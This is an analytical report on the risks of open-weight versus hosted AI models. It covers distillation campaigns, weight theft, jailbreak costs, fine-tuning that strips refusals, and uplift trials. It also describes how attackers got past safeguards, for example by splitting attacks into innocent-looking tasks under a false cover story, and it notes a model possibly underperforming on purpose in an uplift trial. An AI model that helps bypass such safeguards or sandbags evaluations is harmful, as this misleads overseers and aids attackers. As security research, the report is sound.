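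This is why the danger can grow even if the lag stays the same. Open-weight models were still roughly five months behind in December 2026, but K3.1 Pro was the first of them to match Mythos 5's hacking ability.

The same reasoning gives a rough prediction of the lag. If the leader uses *R* times as much computing as a follower, and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, the follower catches up with the leader's old result after

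log *R* / log *g* years.

With sixfold yearly progress, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing would catch up in about 15 months. To catch up in the 4 to 7 months that AISI measured, it would need between about a third and a half of the leader's computing.

Some followers appear to have caught up using much less computation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10^25 operations, and that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24, about an eleventh as many. The two models' scores on Epoch's index, 150 and 148, are within each other's margins of error. The formula predicts a lag of about 16 months, but Moonshot released its model less than six months after GPT-5. Epoch marks its GPT-5 figure as speculative, and OpenAI may have finished training some time before the release, which would make the true interval longer. Even so, the difference suggests that followers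 have other advantages, such as published research, unusually good methods of their own, or the outputs of the leaders' models.

### Copying by distillation

In distillation, the student model learns what the teacher's answers demonstrate, such as how to plan a programming task, when to use a tool, or how to check a calculation. It learns most from the *reasoning*, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer, because these show how to reach the answer. The student can't easily learn skills that the teacher never displays to customers.

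Anthropic has made the most detailed public accusations. In February, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a simple per-account limit would have done little to stop them. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven laboratories based in China and attributed 151 million exchanges to one campaign by Alibaba, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

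Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Claude Fable 5, The Decoder reported. Because Fable 5 was offline for the second half of June, Moonshot would have had less than three weeks of access to it before releasing Kimi K3 on July 16. That might be enough to improve a model in its last stage of training, but not to build one. Older Claude models had been available for much longer.

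The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may have been so much better at general work than at hacking because Moonshot distilled it mostly from Claude's answers about general knowledge and programming. Fable 5's cybersecurity filters would have contributed to this gap. If this is right, filters against misuse also slow the copying of dangerous abilities. But Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, did distil the cyber abilities of leading American models, so filters have not always prevented such copying.

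That post, from October 12, describes new countermeasures that Anthropic says have reduced the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. The countermeasures work largely by restricting access to Claude's reasoning, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

Cutting a distiller's data by 99% may reduce what the student model learns by less than 99%. Such a cut would have left 160,000 of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report. Copying a wide range of skills presumably takes far more than the 1,000 examples that have been enough for some fine-tuning, but a distiller limited to fewer questions can choose them more carefully. Anthropic can count only the campaigns it has detected, and it describes its evidence as early. Distillers also keep the data they have already collected and can switch to another company's model.

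### Theft of the weights

Stealing a model would eliminate the lag for the thief. None of the estimates above would reflect the theft, because they compare models that developers have released.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, set out the standard way of describing the danger of theft. It identifies 38 kinds of attack, from bribing employees to tampering with hardware, and defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should usually stop. Security level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, SL4 most operations by the leading state agencies, and SL5 those agencies' top-priority operations, which might involve a thousand experts and a budget of up to $1 billion.

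The leading companies have not shown that they can reach the upper levels. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it said the new measures should protect the weights from most attackers, including organised criminals. It did not promise protection against states specifically targeting the company or against sophisticated insiders. That is roughly SL3 in RAND's terms, though security may have improved since then. A model that could give one country a military advantage over another would need protection from the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop.

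The size of a model's weights makes them somewhat harder to steal. Copying 1.4 terabytes takes about 20 minutes over a fast data-centre connection of 10 gigabits a second. If the developer limits the data leaving its secure computers to one megabyte a second, the same copy takes 16 days, and someone may notice. Anthropic's 2025 measures included such a limit. A limit like this would not stop a thief who can carry out a storage device or control the system that enforces the limit.

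A thief also has a reason to keep the model private, because publishing it would reveal the theft and give up the advantage. A state that stole the model might keep it private, and then the grid attacker would gain nothing unless they worked for that state. An employee who leaked the weights out of principle, or a criminal who sold them, would do more to spread the ability.

### Which route sets the lag now

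The lag that AISI and Epoch measure seems to depend mainly on how quickly a few developers, most of them Chinese, can build a similar model. These developers have less computing power, and distillation appears to make up part of the difference. Publishing the weights then adds very little time. Moonshot published the weights of both Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro within about two weeks of releasing the models.

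That decision still matters a great deal, because few other developers are close behind. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind the closed leaders on December 3, and the best American one was 177 days behind. If Chinese companies had kept their weights private, people who rely on downloadable models would have been about six months behind instead of three.

Nobody yet knows how much of the catching up comes from distillation. K3.1 Pro is some evidence that developers can catch up without direct access to the most dangerous abilities. It matched Mythos 5 at attacking networks, although Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to vetted partners and filtered the cyber answers of the public version, Fable 5. Moonshot says it used much more computing for reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and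 training rewards its successes. The company could also have learned from other developers' models, or from Claude's answers about ordinary programming, which overlaps with hacking.

Better data could distinguish between these explanations. If Moonshot disclosed how much computing it used for K3.1 Pro and where its training data came from, researchers could check whether rebuilding alone accounts for the lag. If closed developers shared their records of suspected distillation, an outside body could compare the topics distillers asked about with the skills that later improved. If distillation has done much to shorten the lag, open-weight models trained mostly after the October countermeasures should fall further behind, especially in skills that depend on long reasoning. But tighter limits on chips could have the same effect, so a longer lag in 2027 would not by itself show which was responsible.

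## Whether safeguards hold in other people's hands

The capability lag matters less if attackers can already get what they want from a closed model. If the grid attacker can trick a hosted model into writing the commands for the circuit breakers, he doesn't need to wait five months for an open-weight model that can do the same. Keeping a model behind an API therefore prevents misuse only to the extent that the API's safeguards work.

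Supporters of open release have a similar problem once a model is capable enough to be dangerous. They need either safeguards that still work after other people modify the model, or an argument for release that doesn't depend on safeguards inside it.

### How much work it takes to defeat a hosted model's safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) employs people to attack safeguards and records how long they need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together its tests since November 2023. Between one generation of models and the next, the time rose from minutes to several hours, roughly fortyfold, according to the British government's December 2025 announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system AISI tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass, and some companies protected their models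 much better than others.

A safeguard that takes several hours of expert work to break will stop most amateurs but not an intelligence agency. An attacker may need to do that work only once, because a universal jailbreak works for many requests until the developer discovers and blocks it. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation could replace much of the expert labour behind the 2025 figure, although a developer may notice the failed attempts.

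In July, the research group FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to estimate what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. Attacks that FAR.AI didn't try might still succeed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

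If all four models could help with the same attack, an attacker could get that help for less than $300, however much Anthropic and OpenAI had spent on their filters. FAR.AI therefore proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that some developers already use.

The security start-up Gray Swan measures how often a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives Google's Gemini 4 Neon a rate of 5.7% for help with chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological ones. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a rate of 1.4% for chemical weapons. If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would have an even chance of at least one success after about 12 attempts on Gemini and 50 on GPT-6.2 Astra. In practice, attackers learn from their failures, but each attempt also gives the developer another chance to notice the account and close it.

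Protection varies by subject too. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*, an account of AISI's findings, says weaknesses remain, especially outside heavily defended areas such as biological misuse. One likely reason is that few ordinary customers ask how to make a virus more infectious, so a developer can block such questions broadly without annoying many people. Programmers ask about software flaws all the time, so blocking those questions broadly would annoy many of them.

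These success rates don't measure how much harm each jailbreak makes possible, which was the main disagreement over Fable 5 in June. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a common scale for measuring that harm, similar to the one Anthropic had begun drafting with other companies (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

A company that hosts its model can repair a safeguard after it fails, as Anthropic did when it trained a new classifier against the technique Amazon had found. Researchers have removed a model's protections by fine-tuning it on the company's servers, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, but the company can detect such an attack and revoke access. However, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may use open-weight models to discover weaknesses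 in similar closed models, since nobody monitors those experiments.

### Why refusals are easy to remove from open weights

Filters and account monitoring are programs separate from the model that run on the developer's servers. A developer can publish a filter along with the weights, but users who run the model themselves can leave it out. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that only safeguards inside the weights affect these users, and that anyone can undo those too with enough fine-tuning on enough data. A developer can hope only to make harmful fine-tuning laborious.

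A trained refusal is a weak safeguard. A model acquires most of its knowledge in *pretraining*, the first stage, when it is trained on trillions of tokens of text. The developer then trains it to decline certain requests, using far less data. This later training changes what the model does with its knowledge but leaves the knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes fine-tuning as typically adding a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities. An attacker can remove the wrapper by teaching the model to answer, without having to teach it any chemistry or programming.

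In early studies, one team undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing, and another did something similar with only about a hundred examples. Those models are long out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Many attackers now don't need to do any training, because other people have already made thousands of open-weight text models with their safeguards disabled. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on harmless medical notes may make it more willing to answer dangerous questions.

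### OpenAI's attack on its own model

A developer who wants to know how dangerous an open-weight model could become therefore has to test a modified version. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how they tried to make the larger of the two models, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as possible through what they call *malicious fine-tuning*.

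They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who could not train such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests, which reduced its refusals to nearly zero without making it less capable. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols in which it had to find deliberate mistakes. For cyberattacks, they trained it on 264 exercises from hacking competitions.

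The researchers compared the result with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. In biology they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking it. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

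| Test | gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning | Other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions on biological threats | Above the human experts' 20%, below o3 | About the same |
| Practical knowledge that textbooks often omit | One point above o3 | Kimi K2 about the same |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Below the experts' 54%, and below o3 | DeepSeek R1 slightly worse |
| Troubleshooting experts' unpublished protocols | Below o3 | Clearly worse |
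| Four biology tests by the non-profit SecureBio | About level with o3 on average | DeepSeek R1 3 to 5 points worse |
| Professional hacking exercises | Slightly better than before, below o3 | Not tested |
| Attacks on simulated networks | 0% without hints, as for o3 | Not tested |

The published version of gpt-oss scored zero on the written questions because it refused to answer them. Without refusals, the model did better than the experts. A developer that tested only the published version would have missed this ability.

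OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues thought that publishing it would add at most slightly to the biological abilities of open-weight models. OpenAI went ahead with the release. The model passed because it was not capable enough to be very dangerous, even though its refusals had failed completely.

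The test probably understates what a determined attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their software tools were simple, and they did not further pretrain the model on the biological texts OpenAI had removed. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although SecureBio took part in some of the biology tests. But the researchers did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, which would probably have made those models more dangerous too, so the comparison tends to exaggerate how much gpt-oss added to what was already available.

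The cyber results soon became outdated. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete a simulated network attack without hints in August 2025, but Kimi K3 completed one less than a year later, although on a different test. Most of gpt-oss's failures happened because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too soon on promising approaches. These weaknesses have little to do with hacking, and general improvements in AI agents fix them, so a finding that one open-weight model is safe to publish is weak evidence that the next one will be.

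Few developers have published tests like this. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before release. Thinking Machines has also published tests of altered Inkling models. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, calls for more research on such tests.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

O'Brien and colleagues tried to build a model with no dangerous biological knowledge for an attacker to uncover. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. For all but one, they first removed documents related to biological threats from the training data.

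Their filter first searched each document for listed terms, such as "pathogen". About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. A classifier then read the rest and decided which to remove. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two listed terms, about 8% of the pretraining text and 9% of the text for a shorter final stage of training. It therefore also removed a lot of harmless biology.

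To measure what the models knew, the researchers used a public multiple-choice test on subjects close to biological weapons. The test was seriously flawed because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four answers. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version, in which a model evaluates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but performed about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge.

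The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. This took about 10,000 steps, with the weights adjusted once per step, after every 16 passages. The filtered models resisted the attack throughout. Other researchers had consistently needed no more than several hundred steps to undo defences added after pretraining, so O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement.

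They also tested *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a dangerous subject. It worked well at first, but fine-tuning the model, even on ordinary Wikipedia text, quickly undid its effect, whereas the filtered models gained no knowledge of biological threats. The Singapore Consensus describes careful selection of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

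But the tenfold improvement is in training steps, which are cheap for a model this small. The attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. OpenAI's imagined attacker had at least ten thousand times as much to spend, and nobody knows whether the filtered models would withstand an attack with that budget. Fine-tuning a larger model would cost more, and attackers would also have to collect suitable text, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much that would slow them down.

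### What filtering cannot remove

A model can still use information that was filtered out of its training data if someone includes it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions with the help of another AI model, and their filtered models answered them well when given a scientific abstract containing each answer. An attacker could do the same with a textbook or a search engine. Circuit breaking stopped the models from using the abstracts, and models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted several kinds of attack better than models with only one. But every combination of defences failed when the researchers fine-tuned the model and also gave it the text.

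O'Brien and colleagues reply that if an attacker can easily find the information, the model may add little by repeating it. This is convincing for a single fact from one paper, but less so for a plan that draws on hundreds of papers, since a model can read and combine them much faster than a person. A model without the background knowledge might search badly, as non-experts do, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

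Filtering is much less promising against the grid attacker. The texts that teach a model to find a flaw in a program also teach it to fix the flaw, and a model trained without texts about networks would be of little use to the people who run them. The gpt-oss results suggest another difficulty. If success at hacking depends largely on planning, patience and good use of tools, a developer can't remove the ability by deleting documents about hacking. Moonshot deliberately weakened K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits before publishing the weights, but AISI still found the model about as good as Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks.

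Even in biology, filtering does not always work. OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. In their comparison, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. Presumably a model can still learn most of the biology from half the text, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove everything on their subject. Larger models may also need stricter filtering, because they learn more from each example. Casper and colleagues add that developers rarely disclose how much they removed, which makes it hard to explain why one filter worked and another didn't.

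### Defences that failed under further testing

Researchers who invent a tamper-resistant training method often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other teams attacked such methods, even the best lasted only several hundred training steps. Part of the gap comes from the units, since 10,000 examples make only 625 steps if each step uses 16. But outside teams also tried attacks that the inventors had not. One method, TAR, simulates tampering during training to prepare the model for it. Two outside teams found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model's writing less fluent, which is partly why O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison.

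Researchers at Anthropic showed in a small experiment that teaching a model false information could suppress dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tried this on a larger scale by having an AI model rewrite their biological texts with errors. They found no convincing advantage over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better, and that the errors were too inconsistent to give them a coherent false belief.

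More recently, in October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and selective, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". The resistance that O'Brien and colleagues found in small language models may therefore not extend to the specialised models that biologists use. Casper and colleagues report that filtering seems more durable when developers remove a whole field of science than when they remove a narrow topic or try to prevent a general tendency, such as offensive language.

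### What each side can claim

Supporters of hosted access can claim that the best-defended services make misuse considerably harder, and that their developers can repair a safeguard after it fails. Not all closed models are this well defended. Breaking the safeguards of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about as much as removing Llama 2's refusals once did. Hosting a weakly defended model is still safer than releasing its weights if the company watches for misuse and acts on what it finds, but the model's refusals add little to that safety.

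Supporters of open release can cite gpt-oss as evidence that a developer can test a model's worst case and release the model if it adds little to existing risks. They can also argue that thoroughly filtering training data protects against some biological misuse, especially by people who lack the expertise to find and use the missing texts. But Wallace and colleagues expect that, if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open-weight models may reach OpenAI's High level. They say safe releases will then probably need new methods.

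No published method has produced a safeguard that reliably survives modification in a model as good at hacking as K3.1 Pro. The case for publishing its weights therefore has to rest on grounds other than safeguards, such as the limited harm it adds if similar models are already available, or the help it gives people defending their own systems.

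## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

If people can remove a model's safeguards by modifying it, publishing it gives an unrestricted model to attackers, but also to the people who protect networks and watch for outbreaks. The case for restriction therefore depends on how much harm wide access adds after defenders have used the same model. Nobody has measured that net effect for any model. But researchers have measured how much models help novices in biology, companies have described some of the attackers they caught, and there are now figures on how many software flaws defenders have found and fixed.

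### Uplift and marginal risk

*Uplift* is how much better a person does at a harmful task with a model than without it. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, measure it against public tools such as a search engine. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The baseline for marginal risk is instead everything attackers can already get, including other models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word doesn't specify how researchers designed a study or exactly what they estimated.

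Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of attempts at some attack succeed when attackers have only a search engine, and 6% succeed with a new model. The uplift is 4 percentage points, or a threefold increase. But if attackers can already download a model that gives them a 5% success rate, publishing the new one adds only 1 point. If that older model is instead available only through an API whose safeguards block four out of five attackers, a fifth of attackers succeed 5% of the time and the rest 2% of the time. The baseline is then 2.6%, and publishing the new model adds 3.4 points.

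| What attackers already have | Success rate before | Success rate with the new model | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search engine | 2% | 6% | 40 |
| A hosted model that turns away most attackers | 2.6% | 6% | 34 |
| A model that anyone can download | 5% | 6% | 10 |

A developer that wants to publish can therefore report 10 extra successes while its critics report 40, and both can be correct. Marginal risk is the better measure for a decision about one release, because holding the new model back would not remove the old one. Uplift is more useful to a government that wants to know how much danger to prepare for.

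A fair comparison measures both the harms and the benefits of a new model against the best existing model. If attackers gain little from the new model because a similar one is already public, defenders probably gain little from it too.

Defenders can also lower the success rate. To bring it from 6% back to 2%, they would have to stop two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. If they stopped half, 3% of attacks would still succeed, which is 1.5 times the rate before attackers had a model.

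Small steps can add up, as the invented example of Heron showed. If ten releases each raise the success rate by a fifth, as the step from 5% to 6% does, the rate rises from 5% to 31%. To see the total, developers would also have to compare each model with a fixed starting point, such as what attackers could do in 2023. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that a comparison on release day isn't enough to tell how much harm a model will do later, since users may find jailbreaks or fine-tune it.

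Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how a risk rating depends on the baseline. Beam, an open-weight model, scored 61% on a test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens. A score of 31% would beat the median expert biologist answering questions in their own field. Beam came first among the 13 open-weight models compared, but the next four each scored at least 60%. Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", meaning that it makes no material difference relative to comparable open-weight models. The same score would look like a large change if the baseline were a world without such models.

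### A laboratory trial with novices

The largest published laboratory trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without their usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks, including growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a laboratory virus, and nobody taught them the techniques. Together, the tasks resemble the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

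Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The result is too imprecise to show that models are useless. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models might have cut success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish, and with so few completions, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

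Other results suggest a modest benefit. About 69% of the people with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, they estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

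Participants often failed to get useful answers. The models suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded a picture to them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The trial also left out some of an attacker's hardest work, because it supplied a fully equipped laboratory and did not require participants to join the tasks into one continuous project.

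Slight help at each step could still matter over a whole project. If an attack took five independent steps and a novice had a 50% chance of completing each, about 3% of novices would finish all five. If a model raised the chance at each step to 60%, about 8% would. The trial did not find this compounding effect, but too few participants finished to rule it out.

### Trials with questions and written plans

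Novices gained much more from models when the work was on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had answered. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so people who learned to use them well might gain more. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the safeguards.

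Gupta and colleagues, working at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, asked 527 people to each play a fictional attacker with a limited budget and plan an attack. The participants had at most some undergraduate training in the relevant science. One group planned with a search engine, another with an unnamed model that was not yet public. A third group planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which ones were made with the model.

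An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared both when people planned from scratch and when they revised. Only the improvement for radiological weapons met this standard, and uplift was smallest for biology. But the standard is strict, since a model that helped people write new plans without helping them improve old ones would pass as safe. Specialists also rated the model's instructions as expert-level or better in 19% of the biology plans. Amazon changed the model's training and filters before wider release, and a repeat test found no material uplift for radiological weapons.

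Reflection AI's trial is the only one of the four known to have used open-weight models from the second half of 2026. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to plan how to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus, ten with Beam and ten with Kimi K3. Seventeen scored zero. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but most of the difference came from one person with Kimi K3 who scored 56.

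Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't establish that, because it had no group without a model and ten people per group are too few to detect a rare success. One high scorer among ten people is consistent with a true rate from under 1% to over 40%. If a single person could start a pandemic, that high scorer matters more than the median score of zero.

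| Trial | Participants | Task | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work | Mid-2025, closed | 1.4 times the success at a typical task (0.74 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Questions and computer tasks | Mid-2025, mostly closed | 4.16 times the accuracy (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts, 139 of them in biology | Written attack plans | Unnamed, before release | No material uplift in biology |
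| Reflection AI | 20 novices | Written plan for one virus | Beam and Kimi K3 | Median of zero with either model |

The two trials with mid-2025 models predate all current frontier models. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reported in June that leading models matched or beat human experts on tasks combining biology with software. Such models would presumably make fewer of the mistakes with DNA sequences that held back Hong and colleagues' participants. But newer results can also understate what models can do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) warns that a model that recognises an uplift trial may do worse on purpose, which could explain a dip in Claude Opus 4.6's results.

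*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cautions against comparing figures from written tests with those from laboratory work. It also argues that uplift depends on who the attacker is. A lone novice gains information but still lacks skill and equipment, while an organised group can pool both. A state may improve less in relative terms, but even a small improvement could do more damage because the state already has specialists and laboratories. None of the four trials tested such people. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced states develop weapons of mass destruction.

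### Attackers whom companies have caught

Misuse in cyberattacks is better documented because it has already happened. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that evidence had grown of attackers, including groups associated with states, using AI in real attacks. Much of the detail comes from companies that host closed models.

In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. It also described someone who sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and apparently could not have built it without Claude. If Anthropic judged the seller's abilities correctly, this is a fairly clear case of AI making an unskilled attacker more capable.

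Skilled attackers seem to gain mainly speed and scale. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work, and people made a handful of important decisions in each attack. The attackers had divided the work into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that they worked for a security company. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have found login details that did not work.

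Anthropic could describe the cover story, how the work was split between people and Claude, and Claude's mistakes because the requests had passed through its servers. The victims might have found the break-ins in their own records, but they probably couldn't have told which steps a person had chosen and which a model had. Anthropic could also close the accounts and warn the targets.

Reports about open-weight models contain much less of this detail. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that used Qwen 2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to write commands for collecting files from infected computers. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to the Russian military hacking group APT28. Even this malware reached the model through Hugging Face's online service. If the attackers had run their own copy, no hosting company would have had requests to examine.

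Casper's *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* cites a finding by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, that people who make child sexual abuse images prefer open models because they can run them offline with little chance of detection. Hackers who want to avoid detection have the same reason to use them, so a short list of known cases is weak evidence that attackers rarely use open-weight models.

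These cases also can't show how much harm the models added, because investigators can't observe how the Chinese group would have done without Claude. It might have reached the same targets more slowly, or with another model.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, is the best evidence so far of what defenders can do with a head start. By May 22, 2026, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 severe flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them severe. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Mythos Preview also helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. But Anthropic did not give the total number of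 severe flaws that the partners had fixed.

The record of repairs to open-source software is clearer and much less encouraging. The May figures in the table come from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026). The November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard, which also includes findings by other Claude models.

| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
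|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws confirmed by reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Flaws patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

Over those five months or so, the models found about 91 possible flaws a day, and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the 4,458 flaws that Anthropic had reported by November and that were still unfixed. The estimate is rough, because maintainers may speed up, some fixes go uncounted and some reports are wrong. But outside reviewers confirmed 94% of the findings they checked, so false alarms probably explain only a small part of the gap.

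The patch rate for severe flaws was not much higher at first. By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 that Anthropic had reported, or 14%. Anthropic expected more patches soon because most maintainers were still early in the customary 90-day period before a flaw is made public.

The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data they could not check. Anthropic's ledger partly addresses the second complaint by listing a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, so outsiders can later check that the published details match. They still have to wait for those details, because publishing them earlier would help attackers.

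Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the 5,087 reports by November, so unread messages do not explain most of the missing patches. Stenberg (2026), who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, describes the work of handling such reports in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. Reports made with AI used to be mostly nonsense, and he stopped paying rewards for them in February. They have since become much better, which makes them slower to assess. Each takes hours or days to understand, though the fix is usually quick once he knows the flaw is real.

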